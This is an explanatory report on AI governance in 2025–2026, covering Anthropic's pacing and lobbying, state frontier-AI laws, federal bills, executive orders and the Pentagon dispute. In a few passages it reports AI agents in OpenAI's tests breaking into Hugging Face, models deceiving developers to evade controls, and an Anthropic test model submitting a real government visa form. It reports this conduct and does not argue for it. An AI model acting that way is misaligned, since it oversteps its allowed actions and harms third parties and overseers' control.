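The 14-day wait suggests how long the company that talks most about pacing will currently delay on conscience alone. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait at least four times as long. The shorter voluntary wait may be a reasonable response to competition, because a company that waited 90 days while its rivals did not wait could fall behind the leading companies within a year.

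Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and that this record supports his strategy. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes does not, and that in other cases it has little choice because of circumstances that are hard to see from outside.

Critics fault Anthropic for choosing to go public. Karpf wrote in September that Amodei's worry was probably genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". A leaked version of the prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could make safety decisions with confidence. But OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion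 from private investors at the time.

### Anthropic's leaked bill

Lobbying is another test of sincerity, because a company can ask for strict rules in an essay and for weaker ones in private. In June 2026 Anthropic published a detailed proposal for federal law. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regular risk reports and independent evaluation, and argued that any override of state laws should be "surgical". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the company also wanted a government agency that could block risky models. It proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that developers could not choose the most lenient one.

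On 16 October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) found it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and no agency could set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Anthropic had proposed in June to prevent this same problem.

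Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the court would not have to consider the harm from releasing the model. The bill would also override the main state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the bill would probably make dangerous models harder to block.

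Anthropic had an understandable reason to want a judge involved, since a court could protect a developer from a president who wanted to punish it. Hashim thinks the bill was the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" had targeted. That does not explain why the court should weigh only the harm from blocking a model, or why evaluators should certify themselves. Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

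After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Amodei may have believed this all along, but Anthropic took the position publicly only after the leak had given outsiders a chance to object. Public scrutiny, rather than the company's internal safeguards, seems to have prompted the change.

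### Whether outside evaluators stay independent

Embedded evaluators are meant to reduce the need to trust AI companies. Amodei admitted in September that, although Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). An evaluator with an employee's access could look at what the company had left out.

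Karpf doubts that such an evaluator would stay independent without legal backing, and asks who would pay the evaluators and how much. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for $80,000 will eventually apply for one. If the company's own backers pay evaluators as much as its staff, the evaluators depend on the people whose product they are judging. Karpf compares the arrangement to the energy company Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved misleading accounts until Enron collapsed in 2001.

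He also cites the writer SE Gyges on METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and that Amodei had named as a suitable evaluator. Gyges argued that METR was understaffed and not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR had over it.

Anthropic's June proposal would address part of this objection. The Decoder reports that developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. Together with the system for assigning evaluators, this would make it harder for a company to keep using a friendly evaluator. But a rule about existing ties does little about the prospect of a future job, which is a large part of Karpf's worry.

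Amodei's September essay also called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier developers. Until a law requires them, evaluators work at Anthropic by invitation. Amodei says they check that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents and help assess alignment. The role he describes does not include stopping a training run, and a company that disliked the evaluators' findings could end the arrangement.

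### Employees who want training to stop

Staff are often the people best placed to contradict a company head. By July 2026, according to Constantin, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies had joined a call for restraint. VandeHei and Allen report that by late November, some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their companies to stop training new models entirely. In his essay, Amodei confirmed part of the reporting, acknowledging that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed pretraining.

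It is unclear how many people hold this view or how far they would go for it. OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 that nearly everyone acting together can defeat a board. A few dozen researchers who resign over safety have much less influence, because the company can replace them. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio advised people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. If they all left, the remaining staff would probably be less inclined to object.

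In Amodei's Race to the Top, good practices are supposed to spread because future employees choose companies that follow them. Mowshowitz likes this effect but suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. The effect is probably weakest for pacing, since few people choose an employer because it will train its next model more slowly, especially if they will own shares in it.

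Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Some of his employees apparently think it is already time to stop training. Without a law like the one he proposes, he and a few colleagues will decide whether those employees are right.

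## AI laws and elections, 2024 to 2026

Amodei asked Congress for a federal AI law in November 2026. More than two years earlier, California's legislature passed a bill stricter than any state's AI safety law today, but the governor vetoed it.

### Newsom's veto

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack that did $500 million of damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Fines for the worst violations could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train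 the model, and 30% for repeat offences.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and several large investors opposed the bill, and so did Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, who represented San Francisco. Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both houses passed the bill comfortably in August.

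Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. This was a fair criticism of the threshold, but it was a poor reason to leave large models unregulated, and a year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold. The industry's lobbying and his fear of driving it out of California probably influenced him more. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it has not overridden any governor in more than forty years.

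### Disclosure laws in three states

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics what California should do instead. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on it. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Other states moved the same way, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, observed that state bills after SB 1047 emphasized transparency more and liability less.

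SB 53 applies mainly to developers that pass the computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and tell the state's emergency office about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, but it gives no official the power to stop a release.

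In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) explains the reasoning behind SB 53. A state that regulates a fast-changing technology too early may get stuck with bad rules, and one that waits may act too late. The law is supposed to ease that dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own precautions, since they have most of the expertise, and officials check what the companies tell them.

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a stricter bill than California's. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after negotiating changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fines by 90% and brought the text close to California's. Companies will have 72 hours to report an incident. Newsom and Hochul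 both weakened what their legislatures had passed, so the pressures any governor faces probably shaped the outcome in California as much as Newsom himself did.

In July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar, except that Illinois also requires an independent audit every year.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
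|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Outside audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, which adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Anthropic's annualized revenue was nearly $70 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every eight minutes. A fine of that size can't deter a frontier developer by itself, but the publicity might, and so might the risk that a broken promise in a published framework would help someone sue.

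A more serious gap is the narrow definition of an incident. Under SB 53, California's law, a company that loses control of a model has to report it as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 injured nobody, so it is doubtful that the law required OpenAI to report the break-in, the best-known loss of control so far. Ziosi recommends that the state make sure it learns enough about serious incidents and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

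The laws still have effects far beyond their own states. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Writing a separate safety framework for each state would be impractical, so in practice a company will publish one for the whole country. Even the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, approves of the laws' method. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

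### Attempts to override the states

Republicans in Congress had tried to stop such laws before most of them existed. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Senate rules restrict what a budget bill may contain, so the Senate's commerce committee rewrote the ban as a condition for federal broadband money, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, agreed to a five-year version but then withdrew her support because she was worried about her state's protections for children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

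Blackburn's change of mind ended the compromise, but the 98-vote margin shows that it had little support left. Many Republican governors and state officials had also objected. Republican leaders tried again that December through the annual defence bill but failed, and Trump turned to an executive order instead.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered the states' supporters federal oversight of frontier developers in return for a three-year override of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft's wording could override all three frontier laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft was the best federal framework yet proposed, but that its override was so broad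 that the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress changed it.

The two sponsors turned the oversight part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it in July with two more members from each party. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a LessWrong post, praised the seven weeks between draft and bill as fast for Congress on any subject. The July bill also fixed a gap in the June draft, whose definition of a critical safety incident left out models that deceive their developers to get around controls. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out the omission. The bill still barred states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covered, such as safety audits and incident reports.

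### The Senate in September 2026

The Senate had a chance to act that September, while the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's first essay were in the news. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. By the next day they were arguing again about how far it should go. The draft would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable steps against harm (a "duty of care") and let the government block unsafe models. But it would also have overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

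According to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, already had their own bill and pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it. But the midterm elections were then seven weeks away, and on 29 September Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the negotiators might not even introduce their bill before the elections.

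That same day Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass his AI safety bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that requires no recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. One Republican objected. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed the Senate, and he promised to keep trying with the AI safety bill (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, had failed in the same way two weeks earlier with his AI Emergency Button Act, which newspapers called a "kill switch" bill (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

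One senator's objection could block only the shortcut to passing an AI law. The majority leader, John Thune, could still have scheduled a debate, in which 60 of the 100 senators can force a final vote. He had more influence over the result than whoever objected, and he had the usual reasons to wait, including a divided party, an approaching election and a president who preferred voluntary promises. Trump and the company heads signed their accord at the White House while Warner's bill was failing.

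### Three federal bills

By early December the proposals in Congress had become much stronger. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main ones. Trahan revised her FRONTIER Act in November. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The third, the SAFE AI Act, is a draft by House members Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department.

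| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can stop a release | The government, if a model is dangerous | The government, whose approval every release needs | The commerce secretary, if a model is unacceptably dangerous |
| Direct limit on pace | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets one |

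The July version of FRONTIER shows how a power to block models could work. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, the largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation with access to their unredacted records at any time. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full written one. Each extension would need a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

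Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because Merrell had to prove it safe, whereas under this version of FRONTIER a model stays in use unless an official can show that it is dangerous. MONITOR's licensing is closer to the 1962 drug law, since a company would have to wait for approval. An overworked or timid regulator delays useful models under licensing and lets dangerous ones through under emergency orders.

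Under the standard the July bill also set for verifiers, precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $15 billion and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a $1,000 billion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. If the chance is 1 in 50, the expected loss is $20 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability that precisely, so the verdict could depend on which verifier the company had hired.

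Breaking an emergency order could cost a company $10 million a day, about 5% of what Anthropic takes in daily. A company in a close race might pay that for a few weeks' lead. The bill also made wilful violations a crime, and an executive would be less willing to risk a criminal charge than a financial penalty.

SAFE AI goes further on liability by holding developers responsible for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Under a rule like that, Hugging Face could have sought compensation from OpenAI without showing that anyone there intended the break-in. The bill's sponsors also promise fines. Sara Jacobs wanted a law under which "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

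Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE AI the strongest of the three, mainly because it is the first bill to deal directly with pacing. The regulator could make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. It could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban AI research done entirely by AI.

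However, most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed it early in 2027, a company that finishes three models a year would complete four or five more before the main rules applied. Some delay is hard to avoid, because the government would have to write standards and hire people who can test frontier models, and the companies pay such people very well. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but until the government hired evaluators, he would depend on the companies or their employees to report problems.

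None of the three bills overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. Jacobs describes SAFE AI as "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy likes it partly because it leaves her state, Utah, free to set safeguards. But the change may have lost Trahan the support of Obernolte, who led the July bill with her. He has not formally joined the new version, though the two are still talking. In early December, SAFE AI was the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor.

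### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

In October 2025, well before he attacked Amodei's November plan, David Sacks wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state laws that hurt start-ups. A hypothetical audit illustrates his point about fixed costs. If the audit cost $20 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%.

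Legislators have tried to address this by exempting smaller companies. In the July version of FRONTIER, the annual audit applied only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Permanent outside verification started at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. A business that adapts someone else's model would be well below both thresholds. But a start-up with rich investors and few customers could reach the audit threshold and face roughly the 40% burden in the example, so Sacks's objection has some merit for the companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

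Supporters of regulation answer that AI still needs rules, and that the risk of capture is a reason to keep companies from writing them. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and many others, including Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media, asked Congress to have the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory standards. They also asked Congress to require independent audits and leave state laws in place.

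That is a good reply to Sacks, though an official who sets standards can still be too friendly with the industry. The field is small, and people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, a guide to enforcing California's law, have moved to both AI companies and government. One of Ziosi's co-authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since gone to Anthropic, and an adviser, Dean Ball, to OpenAI. Another co-author went to the California office that receives the incident reports. These moves don't show that anyone did anything improper, but a regulator will often need people whom the companies also want to hire.

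Since 2024, AI companies have more often tried to stop or weaken rules than to impose them on smaller rivals. Most of the companies that lobbied on SB 1047 wanted it defeated, and even Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have overridden the main state laws. Sacks is right to distrust companies that help write their own rules, but in these cases they were more likely to get weak rules for everyone than rules that held back smaller rivals.

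### The European Union's AI Act

Europe already has binding rules for the largest models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on sale when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

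A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For Anthropic that would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times the maximum for a first violation in New York. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict a model or take it off the European market. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the parts of the act on uses such as hiring and lending, but it did not propose changing the dates for the largest models.

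In 2025, most leading developers signed a voluntary code that shows how to meet these duties. Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules for frontier AI, centred on safety frameworks that companies publish and carry out. This consensus exists even though the US government opposed the states' efforts for much of that time.

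The EU AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. This is a growing weakness, because developers increasingly use their best models internally long before selling them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's tests, so the act probably did not cover them in full. The EU can heavily penalize a company for selling a dangerous model in Europe, but it has little say over whether an American company trains one.

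### Money and votes in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would write the next laws. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others started Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. It supported candidates who wanted light national rules and opposed state laws like New York's. Brockman was helping to fund this campaign in the year before he signed OpenAI's call for limits on AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, which backed candidates who favoured stronger safeguards.

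Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first public target. Bores, a New York state legislator, had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. But the fund's advertisements attacked him over his former job at the software company Palantir and Palantir's work for the immigration authorities, although one of the fund's donors had co-founded the company. The fund seems to have thought that Democratic voters would care more about immigration than about AI law, or would side with Bores on AI.

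It was probably right about what voters thought. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans wanted to keep safety rules for AI even if that slowed its development. In late 2026 a poll for Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim edits, found that voters wanted the next president to support a slowdown.

Politicians can lose votes by supporting AI rules that most people favor in polls, if opponents of the rules are more likely to vote on the issue. Suppose 800 of 1,000 voters want stricter rules and 200 don't. If 2% of the first group and 10% of the second choose a candidate because of AI, a politician who supports the rules gains 16 votes and loses 20. Campaign spending can also discourage support for the rules without changing anyone's mind about AI, because a legislator who has seen a fund spend money against Bores may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble.

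Democrats won back Congress in November, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings once Democrats take over in January. The result doesn't show that voters chose them because of AI, since a president's party usually loses seats in a midterm election and the parties did not divide neatly over AI. Hawley, Kennedy and Maloy are Republicans who want stricter rules, while many Democrats have taken the industry's side. Angela Merkel's party lost a state election because of anti-nuclear feeling only after people had watched the meltdown of three reactors at Fukushima on television, and no AI accident has yet frightened the public as much.

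Politicians seem to expect AI to matter more in 2028. In articles for Transformer, the Republican congressman Nathaniel Moran urged his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards, and Trahan told hers not to wait for the next presidential election. Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in 2028 to far exceed what the funds spent in 2026, but they edit a newsletter about AI and may overestimate how much AI matters to everyone else.

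Schiff asked in September whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). The new majority can hold hearings and pass bills, but Trump alone can veto them, as Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in California. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Until January 2029, a federal AI law will therefore need either the president's consent or dozens of Republicans willing to defy him.

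### A lawsuit to stop development

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for legislators. On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, an insurance news site, they want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices, and their evidence includes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

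California's unfair competition law is broad, and a judge who finds a violation can order a company to stop. But since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In 2023 the state's supreme court made this easier for organisations, which can now count staff time diverted to fighting the practice as a loss. A court may therefore hear the groups' case. It would be much harder to persuade a judge to halt an entire industry because of a disaster that has not happened, especially while elected legislatures are debating the same question.

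When the Natural Resources Defense Council sued over the ozone layer, it could hold the EPA to a specific duty under the Clean Air Act. No law yet requires anyone to stop training an AI model, so the judge in San Francisco would have to find that duty in a general rule about fair business practices. If SAFE AI or MONITOR became law, a court would have much more to enforce.

The lawsuit could also discourage candour. Amodei and Altman have described the dangers of their products more openly than DuPont did. If those statements help win a court order against their companies, lawyers at other AI companies will advise their leaders to say less.

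## Direct government control of AI companies

Congress has never given an official the power to block an AI model because it is dangerous. But in June 2026 the Trump administration got Anthropic to take two new models offline and OpenAI to restrict another to customers officials had approved. Without a new law, a president can still sign executive orders that tell federal agencies how to use powers they already have. These include choosing whose products to buy, refusing export licences and, under emergency laws, making companies fill government orders first. A company that depends on such decisions will often do what officials ask even when it could legally refuse.

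### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called in Wall Street's chief executives to warn them. The White House then planned an order on AI and cybersecurity. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump cancelled the order's signing ceremony on 21 May because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

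Trump signed a new version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony. It invites developers to let the government test their most advanced models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the order, but taking part is voluntary, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

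President Biden's 2023 order had been stricter in one respect, because it used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers report their largest training runs and safety test results. Trump repealed that order within hours of returning to office. Presidents can impose or remove such requirements in a day by executive order. Senator Mark Warner welcomed the new order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled".

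Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also supported the June order but had a serious reservation about how much discretion it gave the government. The director of the National Security Agency would lead the process of deciding which models needed testing and which "trusted partners" could use them early. Londoño told O'Brien that this could let the government "weaponize" the policy against a company it was fighting with, such as Anthropic.

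### How voluntary testing turned into approval

Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department effectively banned Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by barring foreign nationals from using them. The department administers export controls, and giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can legally count as an export even inside the United States. An online service cannot easily check every user's nationality. Anthropic took both models offline days after releasing them.

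On 26 June OpenAI said it would offer its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only to customers the administration had approved. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials decided on access customer by customer. Hours later Anthropic announced that it could give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. The government had not finished the testing framework promised in the June order, so a developer whose customers it rejected would have had no published standard to meet. By contrast, when Frances Kelsey reviewed Merrell's thalidomide application, the FDA had to tell the company within sixty days what was wrong with it. OpenAI complied but said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

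The practice continued into July. In CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), two people familiar with it said the administration now decided which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official responded in the same report that the government does not approve private companies' releases. That is true if approval means a legal requirement, but OpenAI had just seen the Commerce Department shut down a competitor's product and had good reason to treat a request as an order.

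Londoño's warning looked prescient, since the first company to suffer was the one he had named. However, the administration also restricted OpenAI, whose president had given generously to a political committee that supports Trump. Officials also had good reason to worry about models that can break into computer networks. David Sacks blamed Amodei, who he said had come to Washington and announced that he "had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Blaming him for such an announcement could discourage candour, as could the lawsuit in San Francisco.

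### What the Super Intelligence Force can require

On 29 September Trump told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence". A few days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) to oversee the White House accord and advise on policy. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, a senior defence official, Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that helped start the political fund Leading the Future. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) gives the force's purpose in its title.

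The SI Force's first case began when Anthropic asked a model it was testing to fill in a practice copy of a government visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) counts 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the incident in October. The SI Force then told AI companies that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair any harm, and called this a national security obligation. But its statement named no penalty for companies that fail to disclose, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

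The SI Force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until 12 February 2027 to recommend how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers to report on cybersecurity, biological and other dual-use risks, and control of models. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) notes that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

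On 3 December the six companies that had signed the accord agreed to dates for carrying it out. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and a committee of independent directors should meet to review compliance. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that a company could hire an auditor on time and still have no date for finishing the audit. The controls are meant to cover "critical areas", which nobody has defined. The White House wrote only that the companies "will aim" to meet these commitments. None of the commitments concerns permission to release a model.

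The SI Force cannot fine anyone, but some of its members have legal powers in their other jobs. The FTC can act against companies that deceive the public, so Ferguson could in principle pursue a developer that announced an audit and never carried it out. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may also let the industry set up its own regulatory body. Like the nuclear operators' institute, such a body would probably need a regulator's backing.

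### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most direct conflict between a company's principles and state power had begun months earlier. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and Claude became the first frontier model on the department's classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

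Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until the evening of 27 February to accept. If he refused, the department would cancel the contract and label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. The department also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to cooperate. Amodei replied that the last two threats contradicted each other because they treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it. He wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

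The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders for defence goods and services before those of other customers. It is less clear that officials can use it to make a company change its product, for instance by training a version of Claude that would help with surveillance. Courts have not settled the question, and in the end the administration did not use the act.

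The government used its buying power instead. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department six months to replace them. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would be labelled a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously kept for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He also said that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell to the military, so this could have cut Anthropic off from the computers it runs on. The formal notice a week later covered only the use of Claude in defence contracts.

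The department had a serious argument about who should decide how the military uses AI. Americans elect a president to command the armed forces, and Congress and the courts limit what those forces may do, but nobody elected Amodei. A commander who relies on a supplier's software cannot stop mid-operation to ask whether the supplier approves. Officials also said they did not intend to use Claude for illegal surveillance or to remove people from decisions to kill, so in their view Anthropic was demanding a veto over something that would not happen.

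Anthropic answered that the law had not caught up with AI. Agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing from data brokers, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. A promise of "lawful use" does not rule that out. Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle but argued that current models were too unreliable to choose targets by themselves. Anthropic also said that a company may decide what it sells, and that the department could buy from someone else.

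It did so that night, when OpenAI announced an agreement covering the military's classified networks. Altman said the agreement contained the same two limits, but OpenAI had accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and relied largely on existing laws and its own technical safeguards. A few days later, after criticism from its own staff and others, OpenAI added stronger language on surveillance. Another chief executive in Amodei's position might well have signed, so Anthropic's refusal does seem to have depended on him. But the refusal mainly changed which company the military used, and had less effect on what the military could do.

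Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different procurement laws. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order and one of the two designations. She wrote that punishing Anthropic for criticising the government's position was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", though the department was free to stop buying Claude. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some harm, but gave more weight to keeping judges from managing military purchasing during a conflict. For the time being, Anthropic was shut out of defence contracts but could work with the rest of the government.

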